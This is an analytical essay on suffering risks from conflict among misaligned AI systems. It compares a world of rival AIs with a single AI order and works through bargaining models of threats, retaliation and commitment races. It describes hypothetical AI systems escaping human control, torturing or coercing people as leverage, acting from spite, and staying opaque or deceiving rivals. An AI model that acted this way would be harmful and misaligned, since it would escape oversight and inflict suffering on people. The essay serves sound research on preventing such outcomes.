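# Outcomes Worse Than Extinction from Conflict Among AI Systems, and the Case for Preferring Variance

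## The choice between rival AI systems and a single AI order

An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with what humans want from it. Researchers who study advanced AI worry that misaligned systems could become powerful enough to take control of the future from humans. Some also ask whether the number of such systems would matter to humans.

In a single AI order, one AI system, or a group acting as one, controls a stable world and is not under human control. In a rival-AI world, several powerful AI systems with different goals compete or fight. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, calls a similar pair of outcomes "unipolar" and "multipolar". Its unipolar outcomes include a single superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that shares humanity's values. This section leaves that case out because the argument for preferring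 rivals assumes that the single order means extinction or permanent powerlessness for humanity.

Given that supposition, some people would prefer rival AI systems to a single AI order. A world of competing systems may be more dangerous, but its possible outcomes also have higher variance, meaning that their value ranges more widely around the average, and in some of them humans recover. Researchers who work on extreme suffering reply that this wider range also includes outcomes worse than extinction.

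### Ordering the outcomes

Four kinds of outcome, from best to worst, are enough to state the disagreement:

- **Recovery of human control.** Humans regain a real say over their own future. This has a large positive value.
- **Survival without power.** People go on living, but AI systems take all the decisions that matter. If the lives are worth living, this sits somewhere above zero.
- **Extinction.** There are no people. This is the zero of the scale.
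- **Worse than extinction.** People, or other beings who can suffer, exist in a lasting state that is worse, on a stated moral view, than there being no people at all. This has a negative value.

Zero is only a reference point, and placing extinction there does not make it a smaller loss. A world that falls from +10 to 0 has lost everything it had. The words "on a stated moral view" also matter, because the view determines which outcomes belong in the lowest category. Someone who thinks that any human life is better than none will put nothing there, while someone who gives great weight to agony may put many outcomes there.

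### "Worse than extinction" and "s-risk"

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines s-risks, or suffering risks, as risks of events that cause suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. People often use the term for anything worse than extinction, but this definition is narrower than that in one way and broader in another.

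Max Daniel's talk *S-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017) distinguishes the severity of an outcome, which is how bad it is for one affected individual, from its scope. A fatal car crash is terminal for its victim, but lifelong torture with no chance of escape is arguably worse, even if it also happens to only one person. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier placed existential risks on a grid, as terminal in severity and transgenerational in scope. *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, opens with the question of what a risk with the same scope but "hellish" severity would look like. Here, "worse than extinction" refers to lasting severity, whether or not the outcome is cosmic in scale.

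An outcome can therefore meet either description without the other. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that adds 10²⁵ unhappy beings to a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. That is an s-risk by their definition, yet on many moral views the future as a whole remains far better than an empty one. Conversely, suppose that AI systems kept eight billion people in misery for a million years, with a new generation every eighty years. About 10¹⁴ people would suffer, a hundred billion times fewer than in Althaus and Gloor's example, but this would be worse than extinction on almost any view that allows for outcomes worse than extinction.

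The difference matters most for outcomes confined to Earth. A reader who doubts that AI systems will settle other star systems, or that software can feel anything, may reasonably set s-risks aside. But that doubt doesn't rule out people surviving in terrible conditions on a ruined planet, an outcome bad enough to score below zero on the scale.

The distinction also limits how far the s-risk literature applies here. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. Their claim covers astronomical suffering from any cause, so it is not an estimate of how often conflict among AI systems would leave people on Earth worse off than dead.

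### The case for variance

The argument for preferring rival AI systems assumes that a single AI order is worth about 0, because everyone dies or because what remains is hardly better, and that no outcome is worse than 0. If both assumptions hold, a rival-AI world with any chance of recovery, even one per cent, is the better choice, because its failures are no worse than the single order and its successes are better.

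Take a certain 0 against an even chance of +10 or −10. If losses stop at zero, the −10 counts as 0, and the gamble is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

If losses do not stop at zero, the same gamble is worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0,

which is exactly what the certain outcome is worth. Widening the gamble to +20 or −20 doubles its value to 10 where the floor holds, and leaves it at 0 where it does not.

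A share option works in the same way. Its holder gains when the share price rises and can let the option lapse when it falls, so the option is worth more when the price is more volatile. People who own the share itself do not benefit from volatility in this way, because they also bear the losses when the price falls.

The argument for variance depends on a floor under the losses, but people often forget this condition and treat variance as good in itself. A wider spread has no value in itself to someone who judges by averages, and the gain in the example comes entirely from counting the losses as zero. If the bad outcome is −30 instead of −10, a person who assumes the floor still values the gamble at 5, while the true average is −10. Someone who assumes the floor therefore ignores how bad the bad outcomes are, which is the question in dispute.

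The zero given to the single AI order needs some care as well. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a superintelligence that places no weight at all on human welfare and simply wants resources that humans own or produce. He then weakens the human position step by step:

1. Humans can punish theft, and the AI trades because the punishment would cost it more than theft would bring in.
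2. Humans can no longer punish the AI but can flee to its rivals. The AI limits what it takes, since people who flee produce nothing for it.
3. Humans have nowhere to flee. A sufficiently patient AI still takes only part of their output, because taking more now would leave it less to take later.
4. The AI has no long-term stake in humanity. Humans can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which gives the AI a reason to pay in advance for goods that do not yet exist.

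Human welfare falls with each step, so Thompson gives some support to the view that rivals are better for people than a monopolist. He also gives a reason to value the monopolist's rule above zero. That weakens the case for variance without any appeal to suffering, since a single order worth 6 would beat the gamble above even with the floor in place. The strength of this argument depends on whether human output would be worth having. A system that could make everything more cheaply with machines would have little reason to keep its subjects productive, or even alive.

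### Why rivals might leave room for humans

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons to expect good outcomes in a world of rival AI systems, where variance alone would give none. First, they suppose that each new AI system has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single victorious system would then have a ten per cent chance of being on humanity's side. In a large population of surviving systems, about one in ten would almost certainly be on humanity's side, and those systems could advocate for humans. Second, they add that humans might keep some influence even if most of the systems are misaligned, by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

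In this thought experiment, the world of rival AIs is the less variable option. The single system has a one in ten chance of producing a very good future and a nine in ten chance of disaster, while a population of rivals would almost certainly include a friendly minority. Suppose that a fully aligned future is worth +10 and a disaster is worth 0. The single system is then worth 1 on average. If a tenth of the systems could secure a tenth of the good, the rivals would also be worth 1. The rivals are therefore preferable only if the friendly minority achieves more than its share. That is plausible for bare survival, which may require little from the other systems, but less plausible for the recovery of human control. If the single system is assumed to be misaligned, its one in ten chance disappears, and only the rivals offer any chance of a good outcome.

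The hope of a coalition is hard to reconcile with another part of the same paper. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their models that AI systems do not settle conflicts by bargaining, and they defend this partly by arguing that a stronger system would still gain by attacking after it had received concessions. If a bargain between two superintelligences would fail for that reason, a bargain between a superintelligence and humanity seems no safer. They do allow that large gains from trade might give the stronger side a reason to keep its word, and a bargain with humanity probably has to depend on a similar incentive.

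Rivals also have to last long enough to be useful. In the simplest version of the model, the leading system ends up alone whenever it can prepare an attack in less time than its competitor's lag plus the time the competitor needs to prepare a defence. If the lag is months and attacks take days, the probability of a single survivor is 0.92 or more. These figures are an example, not a forecast, but they show that a world of rivals may be only a violent stage on the way to a single order.

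Other writers give more general reasons for spreading power. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that invites proposals on behalf of the Foresight Institute, lists the dangers of concentrated power, including permanent lock-in of one set of values and a single point of failure. It acknowledges that decentralised worlds have dangers too, such as takeover attempts and the spread of weapons. Most of its remedies, from better computer security to personal AI agents that negotiate for their owners, depend on humans still having some influence, so they help less once humans have lost it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) also warns of a single point of failure, but adds that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing.

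Having more AI systems makes it more likely that a few will be friendly to humans, but also that at least one will be an aggressor. According to *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), one system that gains from seizing power can draw all the others into conflict, even if most of them prefer peace. If each of ten systems has an independent one-in-ten chance of being such an aggressor, the chance of at least one is about 65 per cent.

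Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" of long wars between AI systems. They call their preference for a multipolar world tentative and accept that certain answers to questions about persistent conflict and other threats to human wellbeing could reverse it. In a note to that passage, they include risks of extreme suffering among those threats, but the paper does not estimate these risks.

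### Extinction as the floor

Proponents of the suffering-risk argument can grant that a single misaligned AI order would have zero value, that a world of rival AIs has more variance, and that humans would have some chance of recovery in it. But they deny that extinction is the worst possible outcome. If worse outcomes are possible, the chance of recovery comes with a risk of those outcomes, and the size of that risk has to be estimated.

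The idea of outcomes worse than extinction is older than the present interest in rival AI systems. Althaus and Gloor credit a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, with essentially coining the term "s-risk". The Foundational Research Institute began work in July of that year and was renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. In their 2016 paper, Althaus and Gloor objected to the habit of discussing the future as a choice between utopia and extinction. They compared preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, some of which contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Preferring rival AI systems to certain extinction is a similar gamble. Althaus and Gloor still thought that expected future happiness probably exceeds expected future suffering, if the extremes of each are given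 equal weight.

Conflict is a small part of that paper. Most of its AI scenarios concern a system that is indifferent to suffering and creates it as a by-product, for instance in worker robots or simulations. A single sentence suggests that one side in a conflict might extort a more compassionate opponent by threatening to cause suffering. The emphasis has since shifted. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the institute's research as primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation where powerful AI systems interact.

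The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental suffering, an unintended consequence of large-scale goals, from harm that powerful agents inflict on purpose. A single AI order could cause incidental suffering as easily as rivals could. Suffering is therefore a reason to prefer a single order only to the extent that it would be more probable or worse among rivals. Threats are an obvious possible source of that difference, since a single system would have no rivals to threaten.

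Whether that is enough to reverse the preference for variance depends on several questions:

- By what steps would a conflict between AI systems lead to lasting human suffering, and not simply to human deaths?
- Would capable systems carry out their threats, given that doing so is costly and that both sides could gain from a settlement?
- Do present AI systems threaten, retaliate and bargain in ways that tell us anything about later ones?
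- How bad could a single AI order be, and how probable are its own worst cases?
- Can designers make the worst outcomes of conflict less likely while the systems remain rivals?
- How much good does it take to outweigh extreme suffering, if any amount can?
- How probable is human recovery among rivals, compared with an outcome below extinction?

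## How threats between AI systems could lead to human suffering

A war between AI systems would probably harm people mostly by killing them. Suppose two systems fight over a continent's power stations. Their weapons destroy cities, the electricity fails, and food and clean water run out. People suffer terribly, but hunger and disease soon kill many of those who survive the weapons, and the rest may recover if conditions improve. If the systems have no interest in humans, neither has a reason to keep people alive in misery.

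A threat gets its power from harm that has not happened yet. A kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to bargain with, but one who keeps the hostage alive can hurt him again or offer to stop. If nobody pays, the kidnapper may keep hurting the hostage for as long as payment still seems possible.

A threatener could also threaten to kill people, but threatening to make them suffer often gives it more leverage. Suppose the target AI system values a good human life at +1, a death at 0 and a life of torment at −5. A threat to kill one person puts 1 unit at stake, while a threat to torment that person puts 6. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives more leverage than threatening to destroy or withhold something good, if both would take the same resources. The advantage disappears if the target believes that nothing worse than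 death can happen to a person.

War can cause lasting misery even when no one makes threats. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) suggests that large-scale warfare with advanced technology might be an s-risk, partly because extreme conflict encourages sadism, tribal hatred and the desire for revenge.

### Harm as a tactic

Baumann calls an s-risk "agential" when an agent actively and intentionally wants to cause harm. Most of his examples involve cruelty, hatred or vengeance, but he adds that agents in an escalating war might threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, uses a slightly wider definition that requires only that an intelligent being cause the suffering intentionally. This fits threats better, since an agent making a threat may get no satisfaction from the harm and may hope never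 to inflict it. DiGiovanni writes that AI systems in conflict may create things that are bad by someone's values "as a strategic tactic", even if none of them wants harm for its own sake.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) approaches the same problem through game theory. A compellent threat is a threat to harm a target unless it meets a demand, and Clifton treats carrying out such threats as a failure of cooperation. Doing so is both harmful and wasteful, because the threatener uses resources to inflict the harm and sometimes risks retaliation or legal action. The research programme behind Clifton's agenda prioritises strategic threats against altruistic values on the grounds that they may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, though this is a judgement that no measurement supports.

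*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out everything Bob owns, though doing so costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. The possible results are:

| What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
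| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

If Bob cares only about his average wealth and trusts Alice to leave him alone once he has paid, he should pay when he thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that she will press the button. But once he has refused, pressing it would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing, so she would need some other reason to do it, such as an earlier binding commitment.

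A threat to make people suffer has the same structure, with human welfare in place of Bob's money. If the threat were carried out, people would suffer because of a dispute they may have no part in.

The scenarios below illustrate three ways conflict between AI systems could lead to human suffering. Baumann calls his own examples informed guesses and warns that together they might cover only a small fraction of s-risks.

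### An executed threat against an AI system that cares about people

Suppose system A wants as much computing power as it can get. System B ignores human instructions, but its training has left it with real concern for human welfare.

1. A takes control of a region where ten million people live.
2. A shows B that it can hurt these people and keep them alive, for example by controlling their food and medicine.
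3. A demands half of B's data centres.
4. B refuses, either because it thinks that A is bluffing or because it expects one payment to bring further demands.
5. A carries out the threat, and offers to stop as soon as B pays.

A hurts the ten million people only because B cares what happens to them. If B were indifferent, A might still have a use for the region's land or power stations, but it would have no reason to keep the inhabitants alive and in pain.

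The sequence also ends if B gives in to the threat. People then escape the threatened harm, at least for a while, but B loses half its data centres, and B may have been the system most likely to help humans recover. Extortion can therefore damage human prospects even when no system carries out a threat.

To create a lasting state worse than extinction, A has to keep carrying out its threat for years, perhaps because it is still trying to get what it demanded or has bound itself not to stop. If A stops after a week, the result is an atrocity but doesn't meet that description.

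### Retaliation after a broken deal or an attack

Suppose instead that A and B agree to divide the region's electricity, and that each accepts a penalty for cheating. B cares about people, and A controls a territory full of them, so A chooses harm to those people as B's penalty. To make the threat credible, A builds a separate program that will carry out the penalty for fifty years, even if B has destroyed A by then. B later takes more than its share, or a faulty meter makes it look that way, and the program starts harming the people in A's territory.

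In this scenario, A makes its demand long before the harm. It demands that B keep the agreement, and B refuses by breaking it. An attack by B could also count as a refusal if A had warned B what would follow. The fifty-year term was useful only as a deterrent. Once deterrence has failed, the people in the territory endure all fifty years, which benefits nobody.

Clifton expects machine intelligence to change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves or create successors, and model one another. These abilities would make the penalty easier to set up, because A has to find out what B cares about, convince B that the penalty is real, and leave behind a successor to apply it. The same abilities could help the two systems avoid the breach, for instance by letting them inspect the meter together. Retaliation does not lead to lasting suffering if the systems can correct a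 false alarm, if the penalty falls on machines, or if it ends when B repairs the breach.

Some retaliation involves no such planning. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, DiGiovanni writes that people commonly think wrongdoers deserve to suffer more than deterrence or rehabilitation requires. An AI system that learns from human data might imitate this, as he suggests with the example of Bing's vengeful chatbot. A chatbot's hostile remarks are weak evidence that a powerful system would use resources for revenge. Revenge would also normally target the offender, so people would suffer only if the vengeful system blamed them or knew that their suffering would hurt its enemy.

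### Coercion of humans who still hold something an AI system needs

In the early years of a rivalry between AI systems, people may still run power stations and chip factories, know important passwords or have legal authority over money. Suppose system C needs the engineers at a chip factory and threatens to hurt their families unless they work for it. Its rival, system D, threatens to hurt the same families if the engineers help C. The engineers cannot obey both, so one system will have a threat to carry out. Under a single AI system, they could at least avoid punishment by obeying.

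Clifton lists coercion and destructive conflict among the failures of cooperation he wants to prevent. Coercion can work even if no AI system cares about people, because people care about themselves and their families. In Thompson's economic model, human output gave a patient AI system a reason to limit what it took. The same output can give a system a reason to force people to work, if forcing them costs less than paying them.

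Once machines can do the engineers' work, however, C no longer needs them and may ignore or kill them. Coercion may be the most likely of these routes to begin, but for it to produce a lasting state worse than extinction, AI systems would have to go on needing people for generations or find some other use for keeping them captive. It is therefore the least likely of the routes to last.

### Conditions that must all hold

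An outcome below extinction requires all of the following:

1. Two or more actors are able to do serious harm.
2. Human suffering can change the choices of some actor who has something the threatener wants.
3. The threatener can inflict suffering and keep its victims alive.
4. The target refuses a demand, or breaks the terms of an earlier one.
5. The suffering is severe, and it lasts long enough or affects enough people to make the outcome worse than there being no people at all.

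The threatener must also carry out the threat after the target refuses, and whether capable systems would do so is a separate question. The table shows what happens when one of the listed conditions fails.

| Condition that fails | Threat against a caring AI system | Retaliation | Coercion of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more dangerous actors | A has no rival to threaten | A has no rival to punish | One system may still coerce people, but no rival makes conflicting demands |
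| An actor whom human suffering can influence | The threat has no effect on B | A chooses another penalty, such as destroying hardware | This is unlikely to fail, since people care about themselves |
| Means to hurt people and keep them alive | People die, escape or stay out of reach | The penalty kills people or falls on something else | C loses its workers |
| A refusal or breach | B pays and loses resources | The agreement holds | People obey, though forced labour may itself be miserable |
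| Enough scale or duration | The harm ends, and survivors may recover | The penalty ends | Machines replace the workers |

Because every condition has to hold, the overall probability can be much lower than that of any one condition. If each had a 50 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all five would hold about 3 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, all five would hold about 33 per cent of the time. Nobody knows the right numbers, and modest changes in the guesses make a tenfold difference to the result. DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to expect s-risks to be very improbable: there is no direct empirical evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have incentives to pursue goals other than suffering.

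On the other hand, the conditions may tend to occur together. In Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* (2019), Baumann describes four features of a society that would make extreme suffering more likely or more severe:

- **Advanced technology**, which raises the amount of suffering that anyone could cause.
- **Too little effort to prevent s-risks**, because powerful actors are unaware of them, face strong competition or do not care.
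- **Weak security and law enforcement**, which leaves harmful actors free to act.
- **Polarised and divergent values**, which make compromise harder and raise the risk that conflicts escalate.

Baumann guesses that a world with all four factors would be more than four times as bad as a world with only one, because a society can often make up for one weakness if the rest of it works well. For example, enforcing a basic rule against deliberate harm and threats of harm would plausibly prevent the worst outcomes even among factions with opposed values. Ajantaival (2025), in *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, gives a similar list and also expects the factors to compound, but neither author offers data. A world of rival AIs would start with two of Baumann's factors, since the rivals have divergent goals by definition and there would probably be no authority strong enough to police them.

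Baumann thinks strong defence may be a bigger concern for s-risks than strong offensive weapons, which are commonly feared to encourage a first strike. His reason is that an actor nobody can attack can do what it likes inside its own territory. This is a difficulty for people who prefer rival AI systems, because rivals can protect humans only if they last, and in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model they last when the defender can prepare in time. Strong defences would keep the competition going, but they would also prevent a friendly system from rescuing people whom another system holds.

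A single dominant actor would remove the first condition. Clifton says this makes conflict less likely, at least once the actor has achieved dominance, but he adds that research on international relations suggests the relationship is more complicated. The struggle for dominance could itself involve threats. Baumann writes in a note that even if one system eventually takes over, the agents of the earlier, divided world will have shaped it.

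### Why leverage requires someone who cares

The second condition can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose that A threatens to cause *h* units of human suffering, that B counts each unit as a loss of *w*, and that B believes A would go ahead with probability *q*. Giving in would cost B an amount *d* and would end the matter. B then does better by giving in only if

*q* × *w* × *h* > *d*.

With *q* = ½, *h* = 100 and *d* = 10, B should give in if *w* is more than 0.2. If *w* is zero, the left side is zero no matter how much suffering A threatens to cause.

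AI systems that are all indifferent to humans would gain nothing by threatening one another with human suffering. They would instead threaten things their rivals value, such as data centres or territory. People might well die in the fighting, but no system would have a strategic reason to keep them alive and in pain.

The danger is greatest where some powerful actor cares about people, which is also where humans have the best hope of recovery. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, about one surviving system in ten shares humanity's values and can advocate for humans. The other nine could then pressure that system by threatening to harm the people it cares about. Anyone who counts the friendly minority as a benefit of rivalry must also count this risk, and a calculation cannot treat the two as independent because they occur together. Baumann makes the same point briefly in a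 note included by the Center on Long-Term Risk, saying that more compassion may increase agential s-risks, even though indifference makes other kinds of s-risk more likely.

Humans would not necessarily be safer if no AI system cared about them. A system that cares about people might defend them, move them out of reach or give up resources to protect them, which an indifferent system would not do. If system B cares about people but system A knows that B never gives in to threats, A has nothing to gain by threatening to harm people.

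A's beliefs about B's values matter more than the values themselves. Suppose that B's developers trained it to speak warmly about people, but human welfare has no influence on its decisions. A believes that B cares about people and threatens to harm them. B refuses to give in because it loses nothing if they are harmed, and A carries out the threat to protect its reputation. People then suffer although neither system cares about them. The danger could therefore extend to worlds where AI systems only appear to care about people, which offer less hope of recovery.

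### Spite, human owners and other minds

The argument about leverage covers only harm used as a means to something else. A spiteful system, which wants others to suffer, has reason to harm them even when it has no demand to make and no one is watching. DiGiovanni describes two ways such a system might arise. Training might select for a preference for harming others, much as evolution produced malevolent traits in some humans. Or a mistake might reverse a goal that designers had almost got right, which he calls a "near miss". OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug caused the model to produce as many of them as possible. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so this kind of reversal is a danger mainly when designers try to build a friendly AI system that cares about suffering.

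The risk of spite is not a clear reason to prefer a single AI in control, since that AI could be spiteful too. With more systems, it is more likely that at least one is spiteful, though each may control less and the others may restrain it. Baumann hopes that sadism will be rare and that social pressure or legal protection might keep it in check, but rival AI systems may have no common law. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* suggests that sadism may go along with traits that leave fewer agents in lasting control of the future, so reducing it might leave more agents and more potential for conflict. This is speculative, but if it is right, removing spite might not reduce the danger from threats.

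The claim that some AI system must care about people has a clearer exception while humans still own property or direct AI systems, because humans are then powerful actors who care about people themselves. Clifton notes that cooperation could fail catastrophically among humans who use narrow but powerful AI tools, even if no AI system has broad goals of its own. For instance, one government might use such tools to threaten another's population. This threat to humans would mostly disappear once they had nothing left to give, unless an automatic penalty set up earlier kept running.

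Threats between AI systems could also target beings other than humans. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Alice wants resources from Bob, who cares about animals, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them. An AI system that cares about every being that can suffer would be vulnerable to the same tactic. Its rival might threaten digital minds instead of humans, because digital minds would need only hardware and electricity and could be copied, whereas ten million people would need food, water and medical care. Humans might then escape the worst treatment, but the outcome could still be worse than extinction, because suffering matters whoever experiences it.

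DiGiovanni acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer. A's leverage over B depends on what B believes about this. If B wrongly believes that certain programs can suffer, A could carry out a threat against them without hurting anyone. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes a similar arrangement, in which designers would deliberately give an AI system a harmless extra goal so that threats target that goal instead. If B wrongly believes that digital minds cannot suffer, A gains no leverage by threatening them, though they could still be harmed in other ways.

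### Forethought on the value lost to threats

Most of the writers who have developed this argument work on reducing extreme suffering, but *Convergence and Compromise* belongs to *Better Futures*, a series about how people could achieve a very good future, not only survive. The essay presents trade between groups with different values as fairly promising, but treats threats as a serious objection. It concludes that threats could remove most of the value from futures of trade and compromise, "or even render them worse than extinction".

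Forethought supports this with an example in which executed threats use 1 per cent of all resources. Let the best possible use of all resources be worth 100. The remaining 99 per cent then produces 99 units of good, and the result depends on how heavily the harm counts:

- If a unit of harm counts as much as a unit of good, the total is 99 − 1 = 98.
- If it counts a hundred times as much, the total is 99 − 100 = −1.

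The total reaches zero when harm counts 99 times as much as good. If executed threats used 10 per cent of resources, harm would only need to count 9 times as much. Harm might deserve extra weight on moral grounds, or because suffering takes fewer resources to produce than any good that could make up for it.

The example assumes that everything outside the threats goes as well as possible. In a world of rival AIs where humans have lost most of their power, much of the rest may be worth little. If only a tenth of all resources produced anything good, the same 1 per cent spent on threats would bring the total value to zero at a weight of 10. The 1 per cent is a share of resources, not a probability, and Forethought does not claim that it is a likely figure.

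Forethought's support for the argument is also less independent than it might appear. Forethought says that it has not studied threats in depth, and it refers readers to Clifton and Baumann for existing discussion. It adds that little public writing exists, partly because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely and researchers are reluctant to spread their work. Its contribution is evidence that people whose main interest is a flourishing future also find the argument plausible.

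Forethought also doubts that law would easily solve the problem. Legal systems already punish many threats, especially threats of violence, but they do not forbid every threat to make the world worse by the target's values. Bob can lawfully ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness distresses her. Because this line is hard to draw, Forethought is skeptical that groups with very different values would agree on a stable law against threats. A narrower law against hurting people to influence someone else would be easier to define, but rival AI systems would still need a reason to accept it and a way to enforce it.

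## Whether capable AI systems would carry out their threats

Once a target has refused a demand, carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off. War is wasteful in a similar way. Two countries that fight over a territory could have agreed beforehand on the division that the war produces, and both would have kept the soldiers and money they lost. If AI systems become better than people at working out their own interests, they should notice this, and threats between them might rarely lead to harm.

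Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what could stop two rational states from finding a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He gives the example of two sides dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is worth ½ × 100 − 20 = $30 to each side, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The cost of war creates this range of deals, and a higher cost widens it.

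Leaders may go to war because they are irrational or because the costs fall on soldiers and citizens. Fearon considers this uneven sharing of costs very important in practice, but he sets it aside to ask whether rational leaders who bear the costs would still fight. He finds two convincing reasons why they might: each side has information the other lacks, and neither can commit itself to keeping a deal.

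Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, apply the question to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. In the series' essay on causes, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton keeps both of Fearon's reasons and adds coordination failures, especially incompatible commitments. He argues informally that, apart from a few implausible cases, only these causes can lead rational agents into a fight that leaves them all worse off. He separately discusses agents that do not lose by fighting.

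### Private information

Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate both. Suppose AI system A can make system B one final offer of a share of the $100. B may be weak, with a 30 per cent chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 70 per cent chance. War still costs each side $20, so going to war is worth $10 on average to a weak B and $50 to a strong one. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B is weak.

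An offer of $51 is safe, because B accepts it either way, and A keeps $49. An offer of $11 leaves A with $89 if B is weak. If B is strong, it refuses and they fight, which is worth $10 to A. On average the low offer is worth

0.8 × 89 + 0.2 × 10 = $73.20.

A therefore makes the low offer, and war follows one time in five, although neither side has made a mistake. A strong B cannot credibly announce its strength, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

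Overconfidence on both sides has a similar effect. In Fearon's example, two sides that are each certain of victory value war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. A deal is still possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140 per cent. If war cost each side only $5, that limit would fall to 110 per cent, so it takes much less overconfidence to start a cheap war.

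Proof of strength would help prevent war, and sometimes the possibility of proof is enough to reveal how strong every agent is. The strongest agents reveal their strength because it makes others give in, the next strongest follow so that nobody takes them for weak, and eventually silence becomes a sign of weakness. Clifton notes that this process can fail when an agent cannot prove its strength without also exposing a secret technology or a vulnerability. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, give an example in which an AI system is worse off if it cannot lie. The system defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the system cannot lie, its silence reveals that a weak castle is weak, and the attacker destroys it. If everyone knows that the system can lie, the attacker remains unsure and only raids the surrounding fields.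 A system in this position may prefer to stay opaque, even though that makes war more likely.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to conflict between humans and AI. It argues that information failures are especially likely in such conflicts because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. This conclusion may not fully apply to conflict between AI systems, which might understand each other better than humans can understand them.

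### No way to commit to peace

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if neither can bind itself to a settlement. Suppose A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but will have only a 20 per cent chance once B finishes a new group of data centres. If the winner gets $100 and war costs each side $20, attacking now is worth $40 to A. Later, war would be worth nothing to A, so B could take almost everything without a fight. B would gladly promise A a permanent $50 share, because war today is worth only $20 to B. But A knows that B will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger, so A attacks.

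Fearon argues that preventive wars of this kind result from the lack of a credible promise, not from the shift in power alone. He is less convinced that wars happen because some prizes cannot be divided. Rivals can usually take turns, compensate the loser or draw lots, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, and a loser who could still win by force may not. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible prizes are another commitment problem.

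### Incompatible commitments

Binding promises would solve B's problem with the data centres, but a system that can make them can also commit itself to a demand. Suppose two AI systems want the same resource, and each can build a successor that will fight unless it gets 60 per cent of it. Each system needs time to check what the other has done. If both build such successors before either has checked, the demands add up to 120 per cent and the successors fight.

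Two AI systems can end up fighting without either being reckless. Suppose each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the other is still undecided and would settle for 40 per cent of what they are dividing, and a 10 per cent chance that it has already locked in a demand for 60. If a fight is worth nothing, locking in 60 yields 0.9 × 60 = 54 on average, while asking for 40 guarantees 40. Both therefore lock in 60, and they fight. They would do the same whenever each put the chance that the other was undecided above two-thirds.

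Fearon's list omits this case because he assumes that rational sides will coordinate on a good settlement if one exists. Clifton assumes only that each agent does what seems best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong about what the other side has already done.

The advantage of committing early makes the danger worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, provided that the other can still swerve. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that AI systems could rush to bind themselves for the same reason. His argument concerns agents that judge every choice purely by its expected consequences. Such agents are "bullies", because they make threats whenever they expect to gain from them, and "cowards", because they give in whenever they expect to gain nothing by resisting.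 Whoever commits first can therefore make such an agent give in, if it learns of the commitment before making its own. All the agents would benefit from thinking longer, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems commit to punishing bullying but define it differently. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard ways in economics to split a gain. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

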